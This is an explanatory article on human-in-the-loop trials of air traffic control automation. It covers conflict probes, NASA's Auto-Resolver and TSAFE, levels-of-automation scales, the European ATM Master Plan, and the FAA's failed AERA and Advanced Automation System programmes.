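# Human-in-the-loop trials of higher automation and controller authority in air traffic control

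## How controllers keep aircraft apart, and what automation would take over

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them in an orderly flow between airports. Controllers do most of this work by watching radar displays and talking to pilots by radio. Since the 1980s, researchers in the United States and Europe have tested whether software could take over the central part of the job, which is to notice when two aircraft are on course to come too close and move one of them out of the way. The trials mostly concern en route control, which handles aircraft at cruising height and during the long climbs and descents before and after.

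### Sectors and separation

Air traffic authorities divide en route airspace into sectors, blocks of sky with a floor, a ceiling and sides, and assign a small team to each. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. *Team Position Responsibilities*, a section of the FAA's rulebook for controllers, describes each team member's job. The radar controller talks to pilots and separates aircraft, mainly by radar. The radar associate plans ahead, speaks to neighbouring sectors by interphone and keeps the flight data in order. One person may work a quiet sector alone and a third may join a busy one, but the tasks stay the same. Both the radar controller and the associate must ensure separation, and the whole team is responsible for the sector.

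Separation minima are the smallest distances allowed between two aircraft. In US en route airspace, the FAA's *Radar Separation* requires 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally below 60,000 feet, but allows 3 miles in certain well-covered areas up to 23,000 feet. The FAA's *Altitude Assignment and Verification* sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to 41,000 feet and generally 2,000 feet above that. A controller needs to maintain only one of the two minima, so an aircraft may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them.

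A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will come closer than the minima, and a loss of separation occurs when they do, even if they don't collide. Most conflicts never become losses of separation, usually because somebody acts and sometimes because the prediction was wrong. US controllers see these predictions as colour-coded alerts. According to the FAA glossary entry reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*, a red alert marks a pair whose predicted closest approach is 5 miles or less, and a yellow alert marks a pair predicted to pass between 5 and about 12 miles apart.

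### One pair of aircraft, worked three ways

Suppose two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet, each covering 8 nautical miles a minute. One is flying north-east and the other south-east, so their paths cross at a right angle. Controllers assign cruising altitudes by direction of flight, and since both aircraft are heading broadly east, both are correctly at the same altitude. One is 80 miles from the crossing point and the other 84. They are 116 miles apart, and nothing on the display looks wrong. If neither changes course, they will be less than 5 miles apart in about ten minutes, and they will pass less than 3 miles apart.

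A controller working by hand has to find this pair among all the others. The radar display shows each aircraft's position, height and speed, and the flight data give its intended route. From these, the controller mentally projects both tracks forward. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study by a panel of US experts, lists projecting complex flight paths and watching for rare and unexpected events among the tasks controllers do poorly. It says they are good at solving problems when they have accurate information.

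If the second aircraft turns about 5 degrees now to pass behind the first, the two will pass nearly 8 miles apart. If the controller waits until three minutes before the loss of separation, the turn must be about 15 degrees to achieve the same result, so early detection allows gentler manoeuvres. The controller could instead clear one aircraft to descend to 33,000 feet. A descent of only 1,000 feet would satisfy the minima but would put the aircraft at an altitude meant for traffic going the other way. The controller checks that the new altitude is free, speaks the clearance, listens to the pilot repeat it, enters the change in the computer and watches the altitude readout to confirm that the aircraft descends. As the aircraft nears the edge of the sector, the controller offers it to the next team, waits for them to accept it and tells the pilot which radio frequency to use.

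A conflict probe is software that takes over the projecting. It predicts conflicts from flight plans and radar tracks and shows them to the controller. The probe in US service, described in the FAA's *Decision Support Tools*, also accounts for forecast winds and the performance of each aircraft type. The two aircraft in the invented example would appear as a red alert. The controller could then enter the descent to 33,000 feet as a trial plan and check whether it creates new conflicts before speaking to the pilot. The team still has to act on the alert, because the aircraft will keep converging if nobody does. Under the rule, the team is to "evaluate the alert and take appropriate action as early as practical".

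An advisory tool can go further and propose a solution. NASA, which also does aviation research, tried such a tool in 2012. *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, by Mercer, Homola and colleagues, describes the design. The controller could call up an algorithm named Auto-Resolver, which computed a new path around the conflict. The controller could then edit the path, drop it, or send it by data link, a system of digital messages between ground and cockpit. For conflicts less than three minutes away, a separate algorithm, TSAFE, displayed suggested headings, which the controller was also free to ignore. A clearance the controller sends by data link is still the controller's, but software can also use data link to send clearances without anyone pressing a key.

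In the most automated version of the same design, the software resolved the conflict itself. The pair would first appear in a list with an empty box beside it, because the automation normally left conflicts alone until about eight minutes before the predicted loss of separation. The box would turn white while Auto-Resolver searched, green when it had a solution and cyan once the message had gone to the aircraft. A resolution had to involve less than 90 seconds of delay, a 60-degree turn, a 2,200-foot altitude change and a 50-knot speed change, so a 2,000-foot descent would be within the altitude limit. The pilots would receive the new path, load it and fly it. The automation would also hand the aircraft to the next sector and send the new frequency, so the controller might not have done anything.

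If every solution had broken a limit, the box would have turned yellow and the controller would have had to solve the conflict. This approach, in which software handles routine cases and refers the rest to a person, is called management by exception. Some conflicts appear too late for this, for example when an aircraft climbs faster or slower than predicted. In those cases, the automation sent TSAFE's headings once two minutes or less remained, unless the controller had blocked the message. The two aircraft in the invented example would by then be about 27 miles apart and closing at more than 11 miles a minute.

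### Who does the task, who decides, and who answers for it

Researchers have built scales that grade how far such a transfer goes. To use these scales well, it helps to first distinguish three questions that the trials often conflate: who performs a task, who has the final say over an aircraft's path, and who is accountable if separation is lost.

| | By hand | With an advisory tool | With automation that sends clearances |
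|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the conflict | Controller | Software and controller | Software |
| Choosing a resolution | Controller | Controller, sometimes from a software proposal | Software within set limits, otherwise controller |
| Transmitting it | Controller, by voice | Controller, by voice or data link | Software, by data link |
| Checking compliance | Controller | Controller | Software |
| Final say | Controller | Controller | Controller, if there is time to step in |
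| Accountability for a loss of separation | Sector team | Sector team | Depends on the rules adopted |

Automation can take over many of a controller's tasks without taking over the controller's authority. Software that hands off aircraft from one sector to the next saves the controller work and removes no important authority. A conflict probe also doesn't change who is responsible for a missed conflict, because US rules require the people at the desk to ensure separation whether or not an alert appeared.

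Much of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which can mean accountable for an outcome or assigned a task. *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance* (Prevot, Mercer and colleagues, 2011) uses it in both senses to describe an earlier version of NASA's automated concept. The air navigation service provider, the organisation that employs the controllers, was responsible for keeping aircraft apart, while the ground automation was responsible for detecting conflicts, monitoring compliance and alerting the controller. Only the provider can answer to an inquiry for what went wrong, because the automation's responsibilities are simply the tasks it performs.

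The 2012 design by Mercer and colleagues dealt with this more directly by making controller and automation jointly responsible for separation. The controller was not accountable for a loss of separation if the automation had never detected the conflict, never raised an alert or never issued a TSAFE advisory. That seems fair, since the designers had told controllers to stop checking every pair of aircraft. The exemption does not obviously cover a controller who chooses badly after a late alert, even though most of the time for resolving the conflict has already gone.

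Controllers also need time to use their authority. Under the same design, the controller could stop a TSAFE message, but TSAFE dealt with conflicts less than three minutes away, and its messages went out two minutes before the conflict. That left the controller at most about a minute to notice the problem, form a different plan and block the automation. If a conflict was first detected less than two minutes away, the controller had almost no chance to intervene before the message went out.

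Authority could also pass from controllers to pilots. Under self-separation, flight crews use onboard software to keep their own aircraft clear of others. The National Research Council suggested that, from the controller's side, losing authority to pilots and losing it to automation may raise equivalent problems for workstation design.

### Why planners wanted more automation

There is usually plenty of room in a sector for more aircraft. What limits the traffic, according to Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, is how many aircraft controllers can safely manage. For years the FAA turned this into a number with a very simple formula. It assumed that each aircraft needs 36 seconds, or 0.6 minutes, of a controller's time. If aircraft spend T minutes in the sector on average, the number that one controller can handle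 at once is

N = T / 0.6

Six minutes gives 10 aircraft and nine minutes gives 15. The FAA capped the result at 18 and let local facilities adjust it by three either way. The number, called the Monitor Alert Parameter, is a threshold for warning traffic planners, not a hard limit.

Hanson and colleagues accepted the reasoning but objected to using 36 seconds for every sector. Two merging streams of traffic demand more attention per aircraft than a single stream in level flight, so the formula could allow too many aircraft in complicated sectors and too few in simple ones. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) gave a similar reason for replacing the 1995 formula with a model based on workload. The current rule, the FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, still bases the limit on controllers' workload.

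When a sector is about to exceed its aircraft limit, managers can accept the extra load for a short while, add a controller or split the sector. Splitting does not always help. Under the old formula, a sector that takes ten minutes to cross could hold 17 aircraft. If it were split across the flow of traffic into two sectors that each take five minutes to cross, each could hold 8, for a total of 16. If these measures are not enough, planners have to space aircraft further apart, reroute them or hold them on the ground, which delays airlines and passengers.

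Prevot and colleagues made this case for automation, citing FAA forecasts that en route centres would handle 25% more aircraft by 2020 and over 50% more by 2030. They argued that controllers separating each aircraft by hand could not handle that growth. They were less sure that the whole country would ever need capacity for two or three times the traffic, but thought much higher capacity would be worth having even in a few places. The National Research Council also cited safety and airlines' thin profit margins as pressures to automate, but rejected the idea that technology should be used just because it exists.

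In the old formula, automation would raise capacity by shrinking the 36 seconds. An advisory tool can trim that time, but someone still has to read, judge and act on each alert. Larger gains, such as doubling the traffic, require the controller to stop giving most aircraft any individual attention, and that detachment makes it hard for a person to take over again.

### Testing with people in the loop

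Engineers can study much of this without people. In a fast-time simulation, a computer runs thousands of flights faster than real time and counts the conflicts that an algorithm resolves. This doesn't show what a controller notices, trusts or forgets, so researchers also use human-in-the-loop simulations, in which people, usually controllers and pilots, work simulated traffic in real time. The researchers can change which tasks the software performs and what the controller may overrule, and measure workload, losses of separation and awareness of the traffic. Accountability is much harder to reproduce. Researchers can tell participants who would answer for a loss of separation, but no passengers are at risk and nobody's licence depends on the outcome.

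The main worry such simulations have to address is the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who has been watching automation tends to take over more slowly, or less well, than one who has been doing the task. People are less aware of changes made by someone or something else than of their own, so a controller may not know that one of two aircraft has left 35,000 feet, or why. If the automation fails at that moment, the controller has to work out the traffic situation again before acting, and a fuller sector has more aircraft to take in and less space between them.

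## Scales that describe how much is automated

The out-of-the-loop problem ought to get worse as automation does more of the work. Testing that idea requires some way of saying how much the automation does. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale in 1978, when they were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the version that most later researchers use, its ten levels run roughly as follows:

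| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
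| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if the computer's own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

For a controller, the biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the aircraft makes a suggested turn only if the controller approves it, while at level 6 it turns unless the controller objects in time.

The scale works less well for software that helps people understand a situation. A conflict probe, for example, warns of conflicts but doesn't suggest solutions. Since the ten levels grade only deciding and acting, the probe is rated level 1, the same as a controller with no computer.

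In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed splitting a task into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. For the two airliners converging at 35,000 feet, information acquisition means collecting their positions, routes and speeds. Information analysis means projecting both paths and finding that they will come too close. Decision and action selection means choosing a descent to 33,000 feet, and action implementation means sending the clearance and entering the change in the computer.

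The split also helps classify systems that are good at choosing an action but do little to carry it out. Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024) point out in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* that a single scale has no unambiguous place for such a system. But Parasuraman and his co-authors gave a full list of levels only for decisions, so anyone grading the other three functions had to improvise.

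### SESAR's four scales

In 2012, Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg published the Levels of Automation Taxonomy of SESAR, the European Union's research programme for modernising air traffic management. The taxonomy has a separate scale for each function, and the scales are labelled A to D. *Guidance Material for HP Automation Support* (Save, Tomasello and colleagues, 2013) defines every level ("HP" stands for human performance).

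The taxonomy has six levels for acquiring information, six for analysing it, seven for deciding and nine for acting. Descriptions of it usually count one fewer on each scale because they leave out level 0, at which the person works without any tool. Level 1 covers aids that aren't automated, such as the paper strips on which controllers write flight details, and software first appears at level 2.

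On the two information scales, the levels differ mainly in who controls the software's settings. At A3, the user decides how the software filters and highlights information. At A4 and A5, the designers decide, and the user can see their criteria only at A4. At B3, the software analyses the situation when asked and raises an alert if it finds something. It follows parameters set by the user at B4 and by the designers at B5.

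The other two scales concern authority more directly:

| Level | Deciding (C) | Acting (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Software proposes options, and the person may choose something else | Software helps with an action, but the person starts each one |
| 3 | The person must pick one of the software's options or ask for new ones | The person starts a sequence of actions and can change or stop it |
| 4 | Software decides and informs the person | The person starts the sequence and can stop it |
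| 5 | Software decides and informs the person only on request | Software starts the sequence, and the person can change or stop it |
| 6 | Software decides without informing the person | Software starts the sequence, and the person can stop it |
| 7 | No such level | Software starts the sequence, and the person sees only part of it and has few chances to stop it |
| 8 | No such level | The person can neither watch nor stop the sequence until it ends |

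The controller loses some freedom at C3, where a person still makes the choice but can't use a better solution than the software's. Authority over the choice passes to the software at C4, and authority to begin acting passes at D5. The controller can still stop the action at D6, so they don't really lose the final say until D7 or D8.

The decision and action levels can vary independently, within limits. Save and colleagues note that C4 can be combined with D2, so that the software decides and a person acts. In airliners, for example, the collision avoidance system instructs the pilots to climb or descend, and they fly the manoeuvre. An Airbus function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre raises the action level, but the collision avoidance system still chooses it. At C5 and C6, however, the action level must be at least D5, because a person can't carry out a decision they haven't been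 told about.

The SESAR team worked from existing theory and from 26 examples of automation, nine in aircraft and 17 on the ground. Each example is a single function, so a tool with several functions can appear several times. The team looked for innovations that changed how people and software work together, and excluded systems that had been in service in Europe for more than ten years. The team also depended on the documents its members could obtain, and Save and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the sample. Nearly all the ground functions monitor, alert, plan or advise, so the upper half of the action scale is probably based more on theory than on experience in control rooms.

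### Classifying three systems

The three systems below show what the separate scales add. The second and third come from the 2012 NASA design by Mercer and colleagues. The second is the Auto-Resolver algorithm, used when a controller requests a solution, and the third is the TSAFE algorithm, used to send a late heading change automatically.

| | Conflict probe | Tool that proposes a resolution | Software that sends a resolution unless stopped |
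|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A4 or A5 | A4 or A5 | A4 or A5 |
| Analysing information | B5 | B5 | B5 |
| Deciding | C0 | C2 | C4 |
| Acting | D0, by voice | D2, by data link | D6, or D7 if the conflict appears late |
| Sheridan and Verplank's scale | 1 | 4 or 5 | 6 |

All three systems score near the top for information. The probe reaches B5 because its designers set the distances that trigger an alert. It counts as A4 or A5 depending on how much of its filtering the controller can see. The systems differ only in what happens after the software finds a conflict, so "highly automated" could describe any of them, including the probe, which leaves every decision to the controller.

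Auto-Resolver is at C2 because the controller could edit its solution or drop it. The level depends on the controller's options as well as on the algorithm, so the same algorithm would be at C3 if the controller could only accept the solution or request another.

TSAFE is harder to place. The controller could block its message beforehand, which suggests D6, but conflicts that appeared late left almost no time to do so. D7 describes those cases better, even though the software is the same. The SESAR definitions cover whether a person can interrupt an action but don't specify how much time the person needs to do it.

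GALA, a scheme by Ruscio and colleagues at Airbus, keeps the four functions and gives each six levels. At level 3 for decisions, the software chooses an option and the operator must have "adequate time to veto" it. The designers must also specify what happens after a veto. GALA does not set how many seconds are adequate for a controller with 20 other aircraft to watch.

They apply GALA's scales to an arrival manager, which calculates the best landing order for aircraft approaching an airport. The software might show the controller that a flight needs to lose two minutes, and the controller then decides how to slow it down and instructs the pilots. This rates as level 3 for acquiring information, 5 for analysing it, 2 for deciding and 0 for acting. If the software selected the instructions itself, subject to a veto, and sent arrival times to the aircraft, the decision level would rise to 3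 and the action level to 4. As with the three conflict tools, the controller's job would change greatly while the two information levels stayed the same.

### The levels in the European ATM Master Plan

SESAR's four scales have 28 steps in total, which is too many for a public timetable. The European ATM Master Plan, the EU's plan for modernising air traffic management, uses one shorter scale for all four functions. In the 2020 edition, this scale had six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) uses five levels and names the controller's role at each level above 0.

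| Level | 2020 edition | 2025 edition | Controller's role and authority, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **Low automation.** Software helps to collect and analyse information | **Low automation.** The same, with the controller taking every decision | No named role; full authority |
| 1 | **Decision support.** Software also helps to select actions for some tasks | **Decision support.** Software shows several options or the range of workable solutions, and the controller chooses and acts | Enhanced decision-maker; full authority |
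| 2 | **Task execution support.** Software also helps to carry out some tasks, but a person always initiates the action | **Resolution support.** Software proposes the best solution, the controller approves or replaces it, and software carries it out | Director; full authority |
| 3 | **Conditional automation.** Software helps with most tasks and can initiate some actions | **Conditional automation.** Software selects and carries out solutions, and the controller supervises and can override them | Supervisor; partial authority |
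| 4 | **High automation.** Software helps with all tasks and can initiate most actions | **Confined automation.** Software decides and acts silently within a set scope, and asks for supervision outside it | Safeguarder; limited authority |
| 5 | **Full automation.** Software does everything in all conditions, with no human operator | No such level | None |

In both editions, the main boundary is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, software acts only on a person's decision, and from level 3 it can act on its own. The conflict probe is at level 0. The tool that proposes a resolution is at level 1 or 2, depending on how much of the execution it takes over, and the software that sends a resolution unless someone stops it is at level 3.

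Above the boundary, the step from level 3 to level 4 depended in the 2020 edition on how many tasks the software performed and how many actions it could initiate, whereas in the 2025 edition it depends on whether the controller actively supervises. The newer definitions are easier to apply to a single tool because they don't require counting everything else in the control room. They also no longer provide for a system without people.

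The 2025 version of level 2 gives the software more discretion than the controller's "full authority" suggests. After the controller approves a solution, the software carries it out "when due and if safe". For example, the controller might approve a descent that the software sends four minutes later. If traffic changes in the meantime, the software has to determine whether the plan is still safe. A controller who is by then working on another problem may not know whether the aircraft has received its instruction.

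The supervisor at level 3 also decides which aircraft to hand to the automation. Neither the ten-level scale nor SESAR's four scales describe this authority. A controller could keep a flight with an unusual problem and leave twenty routine ones to the software. The controller can also override the software, for example because they know an operational fact that it lacks.

The safeguarder has less information at level 4, where the software handles traffic silently and requests help when it is at risk of leaving its permitted scope. Any intervention by the controller returns the system to level 3. If the software does not detect that it is nearing its limits, the controller may receive no request and have little other reason to look. Even when a request does come, the controller must take over a situation that is, by definition, too complex for the automation, after a period of doing very little.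 The plan states that people and automation will "share responsibility" for safety, but it does not specify who would be accountable for a loss of separation.

The plan's timetable is ambitious. It describes controllers in 2025 as getting limited help from conflict detection and resolution tools and giving most clearances by voice. Under the plan, European air traffic management is to operate at level 0 with some machine learning in 2030, at level 2 in 2035, and at level 4 for certain phases of flight in 2045. Level 1 has no target date, so the move from software that informs controllers to software that carries out approved solutions is to happen within five years.

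The tools the plan lists for 2035 don't clearly meet the definition of level 2. They include speech recognition, guidance that directs the controller's attention, and better trajectory prediction, which mainly help with information. The plan also calls for better conflict resolution tools and data link clearances that combine lateral and vertical instructions. These come closer to the definition, but a resolution tool that leaves the controller to act would reach only level 1. The date for level 4 depends on new control systems that are still being researched.

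### The dispute over whether the scales are useful

A planner can use these levels to say what a system should do. Researchers have also hoped to predict how people will perform from them, which is much harder. The best evidence in favour is a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once software moved from analysing information to selecting actions. If that holds for air traffic control, a tool that proposes resolutions is more likely to cause this harm than a conflict probe.

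Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that it holds for any complex job. They were replying to David Kaber, a human factors researcher who had reviewed the weaknesses of the level scales but still wanted to keep them. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They then examined these four separately, along with their own study of licensed nuclear power plant operators.

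Their measure was Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and here compares rankings by degree of automation and by quality of result, with 0 meaning no consistent relationship. One of the four experiments, by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman in 2005, used en route controllers. Tau was 0 on every measure in that experiment: two kinds of task performance, each with and without the automation, workload, and situation awareness. Routine performance improved with automation in a study of airline pilots but got worse in the study of military personnel working outside their expertise. The nuclear operators' performance and workload showed no relationship with automation, but their situation awareness improved with it, the opposite of what one would expect from the out-of-the-loop problem.

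This evidence shows that the student results don't necessarily apply to professionals, but not that the level of automation makes no difference to them. The method ranked two conditions differently only when the difference between them was statistically significant, so a small experiment could score 0 because it had too few participants. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method. Five studies of such different jobs would also be unlikely to reveal a common pattern even if there was one.

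They also describe practitioners who tried the levels and gave up on them. Several airlines had told pilots to treat cockpit automation as a fixed set of ordered levels. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations that have no single order, and the airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had discussed the levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

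Kaber, by their account, accepts that individual experiments conflict, that researchers should study realistic work, and that trust and teamwork also affect the outcome. But he considers the levels handy and the best guidance researchers can currently offer designers, who would have none if the field dropped the levels. He wants more finely divided levels that might predict behaviour better, and cites the car industry's adoption of levels for driving automation as a sign of their value.

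Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of a replacement doesn't make levels of automation good predictors. They also doubt that finer levels would help, since researchers have never had the huge amounts of performance data that such models need. They would rather build prototypes, test them with professionals in realistic simulators and draw lessons from the results. Their case against using the levels for prediction is persuasive, at least until someone shows that the predictions hold for experienced operators. Kaber has the better case on using the levels to describe systems, because an experimenter who reports only that a system was "more automated" leaves out whether it found the conflicts, chose the turns or sent them.

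Sheridan has moved towards the critics. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that he never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation". In a reply to Kaber, excerpted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he argued that dividing work between people and machines may never become a science, and that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience and trial and error. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge the criticisms but point out that engineers must still decide what the person and the machine will each do before they can design a screen.

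Some of those design choices do not appear on any of the scales. Jamieson and Skraaning ask, for instance, whether one crew member or the whole crew should deal with the automation. The scales refer to a single "human", but a busy en route sector has a radar controller and an associate who are both responsible for separation. A proposed resolution could appear on either screen or on both, and the system would be at C2 in every case. The difference matters if each controller assumes that the other is dealing with the proposal.

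## Programme records: the FAA's plan to automate en route control, 1981 to 1994

In the early 1980s, the FAA planned to move en route control from near the bottom of these scales to near the top in about 15 years. In the final stage of its programme, Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), software would find conflicts, choose resolutions and send them to aircraft while controllers supervised. The FAA never reached that stage. AERA depended on a new computer system, and the project to build that system collapsed in 1994. Engineers and controllers still disagree about what to learn from the failure.

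### The 1981 concept

*The AERA Concept* (Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis, 1981), written on behalf of a team of experts, described the finished system. Software would project flight plans 10 to 30 minutes ahead across a region of several sectors, look for conflicts, and resolve them with as little change as possible to the routes pilots had requested. It would then send clearances by data link or synthetic voice and check that aircraft followed them.

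The controller was to be "the manager of AERA", who could step in at any point, would handle situations that needed human judgment, and would remain available to negotiate clearances with pilots. But controllers would no longer have to picture, plan and monitor the whole flow of traffic.

The team wanted to save fuel as well as labour. Aircraft flying from New York to Washington, for example, were most fuel-efficient at 24,000 to 26,000 feet, but until shortly before 1981 the rules had kept them at 16,000 or 17,000, where they burned 7 to 8 percent more. The rules separated whole streams of traffic in advance so that controllers didn't have to coordinate each flight. The team calculated that without the rules, a potential conflict with the higher stream would arise only 1 percent of the time. Software that could find and resolve those conflicts would let the other pilots fly where they wanted.

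The team's boldest claim was that designers could build the system so that its failures would endanger no aircraft. If a control centre lost some or all of its computers, traffic would automatically fall to a level that controllers could handle with whatever still worked. The system would also continually calculate backup clearances and store them at neighbouring centres and at radar and radio sites, to be transmitted if the centre failed. The team thought this would probably protect aircraft better than the existing arrangements, because engineers would plan for failure from the start.

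No trial supported this argument about design. Reducing the flow into a sector does nothing about the aircraft already there, which may take ten minutes to cross it. Meanwhile, controllers would face the out-of-the-loop problem with the sector still full. The stored clearances would help only if they still suited the traffic and reached the aircraft. The team insisted that no failure could be allowed to put controllers in a situation they could not handle, but only experiments could show what they could handle.

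### From alerts to automatic clearances

The FAA did not intend to introduce all this at once. Lipps and Swedish (1983), in *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages*, divided AERA's three stages into six packages:

| Package | What the software would do | What the controller would do |
|---|---|---|
| AERA 1.01 | Predict each aircraft's path and warn of conflicts with other aircraft, restricted airspace or terrain | Work out and issue every resolution |
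| AERA 1.02 | Also look further ahead, allow for moving weather and give reminders of planned clearances | The same, with more help in planning |
| AERA 2.01 | Suggest a general manoeuvre | Fill in the details and issue the clearance |
| AERA 2.02 | Offer several complete resolutions and transmit the chosen one by data link | Approve one or devise another |
| AERA 2.03 | Offer one resolution and, after approval, transmit the clearance unless vetoed | Approve the resolution, then hold or cancel the clearance if necessary |
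| AERA 3 | Resolve routine conflicts and transmit the clearances without approval | Deal with unusual cases and change or cancel the software's plans |

For the two airliners converging at 35,000 feet, AERA 1 would warn of the conflict and leave the rest to the controller. AERA 2.01 might suggest that one aircraft descend, and the controller would choose the altitude, such as 33,000 feet. AERA 2.02 could offer that descent and a turn as alternatives, each ready to send. AERA 2.03 would show only the descent. After the controller approved it, the clearance would appear on the screen and go to the aircraft a set time later unless the controller stopped it. AERA 3 would send the descent clearance without the controller's approval.

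In AERA 3, the controller would keep "the ultimate responsibility" but would get advance notice of the software's planned actions only "as feasible". Lipps and Swedish did not explain how a controller could be responsible for a clearance that the software issued without notice. They also did not treat AERA 3 as certain, writing that full automation might never be completely achieved.

The early packages also depended heavily on controllers keeping the computer up to date. If a controller told a pilot to descend but didn't enter the change, the software would keep projecting the old path and could warn of a conflict that no longer existed or miss a new one. Lipps and Swedish called good data entry critical to the accuracy of both the predictions and the functions that used them.

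The planners preferred small steps because a sudden change to full automation would require extensive retraining and be very hard to reverse. Each package was to work as a complete system even if the FAA never built the next one. This precaution proved sensible, because only the first stage led to a tool that controllers used widely.

The dates began to slip early. In 1984, the FAA expected AERA 2 to be operating by 1994 and AERA 3 by 1996. A year later, it planned to introduce AERA 1 in 1992, the first parts of AERA 2 in 1997 and AERA 3 around 2000, according to the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress (GAO, 1985). The FAA had not yet begun to write specifications for AERA 3.

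### Objections at the time

*Scenarios for evolution of air traffic control* (Wesson, 1981), a report for the FAA by the research institute RAND, proposed an alternative called shared control, in which software would assist controllers who stayed involved in the routine work and kept the decisions. The packages that the FAA described two years later would have included a similar stage, AERA 2.02, which also left the choice of resolution to the controller. The main disagreement was over whether to stop at that stage and accept a smaller gain in capacity.

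Congress's technology advisers were more hopeful about AERA, which they described as management by exception. The Office of Technology Assessment (1982), in *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System*, reported early estimates that AERA could save domestic airlines $250 million a year in fuel and let each controller handle perhaps twice as many aircraft. It also reported a labour saving of $300 million a year for the government. En route centres cost $375 million to run in 1979. The estimate assumed that traffic growth would multiply this cost by 1.6 and that AERA would then save half of it:

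$375 million × 1.6 × 0.5 = $300 million

The result depends almost entirely on the assumed saving of half. The optimistic figures came from AERA's supporters. An FAA director supplied the estimate that productivity would double, and the $300 million figure came from Goldmuntz's team.

Controllers' mistakes, such as forgetting something or coordinating badly, accounted for about 60 percent of losses of separation. The Office of Technology Assessment thought well-designed automation could prevent many of these mistakes, because computers are good at repetitive work that demands constant attention.

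But the Office also thought that controllers would have difficulty working the traffic manually after AERA failed unless they had adequate automated backup. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis had expected controllers to recover the traffic with whatever resources remained. If the Office was right, those resources had to include other computers that could do much of the work, and designers had to worry about undetected software errors. The system would also have to hold controllers' attention and give them enough information to respond promptly when something unusual happened.

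The FAA had planned simulations with controllers that could have tested some of these worries, but GAO found in 1985 that most would not take place before the specifications went into the production contract. The FAA's first test facility could simulate only a few flights, and controllers couldn't interact with the simulated aircraft. In 1983, the FAA decided to develop better facilities, including one to test whether AERA would suit controllers' work. It planned to start those tests in mid-to-late 1984 but underestimated the software needed. It gave contractors the AERA 1 specifications without running the tests, and planned to do the same with the AERA 2 specifications in January 1986.

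The lack of tests mattered even for AERA 1, the simplest stage. Controllers who reviewed it asked the FAA to try out its conflict probe, which predicted conflicts 20 minutes ahead, before putting it in the contract, to see whether it would give too many false alerts. A controller who keeps checking false alerts may stop using the probe, and the later stages relied on the same kind of prediction.

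GAO, in *Air Traffic Control* (1986), went further and called the risks of the FAA's strategy unacceptably high. It recommended testing prototypes of the critical components under realistic conditions before awarding the contract. In testimony the following year, *Federal Aviation Administration's Acquisition of the Advanced Automation System* (1987), GAO still considered the planned simulation and prototype testing inadequate. White (1988), in *Federal Aviation Administration's Advanced Automation System Investment*, told a House committee on GAO's behalf that by April 1988 the FAA appeared to have generally complied with the committee's instructions to obtain more technical information and change its test plans.

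### How the Advanced Automation System failed

AERA was the most ambitious part of a much larger purchase. Its functions would run on the Advanced Automation System (AAS), which was to replace the computers, software and workstations that controllers used. In 1985, the FAA expected to spend about $260 million on AERA and $3.2 billion on AAS.

Government guidance favoured building and testing a working version of such a system before ordering production. The FAA decided to skip that phase, mainly because it would delay the new workstations by two years and lose about $200 million in savings from higher productivity. This figure came from a 1981 estimate that the workstations would eliminate 1,800 controller positions and save $100 million a year. By 1984, the FAA expected to eliminate only 800 positions. GAO calculated that this would save $48 million a year at $60,000 per controller, so a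 two-year delay would cost about $96 million. The FAA had hired a contractor to check the productivity estimates but cancelled the contract before the contractor validated the figure of 800.

The FAA spent about $500 million on a competition between IBM and Hughes Aircraft to design AAS. In July 1988, it awarded IBM a $3.6 billion contract to finish the design and build the system. Hughes protested, and IBM could not resume work until November. By July 1989, a joint FAA and IBM task force was predicting a delay of at least ten months. The estimate rose to 13 months in October 1989 and had reached 19 months by the time GAO published *Air Traffic Control* (1990).

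The first step, the workstations, was delayed. They required about a million lines of software in Ada, a fairly new programming language, and IBM had started writing it before the FAA had settled its requirements. In November 1989, 135 questions about the requirements were still open, and about 45 remained in April 1990. The open questions included how to display tables and aeronautical charts. IBM officials told GAO that the FAA had set the schedule, and that they had considered it unrealistic but accepted the challenge. FAA officials replied that IBM had not objected at the time, and mainly blamed IBM's performance. GAO attributed the delay to the unsettled requirements and the schedule.

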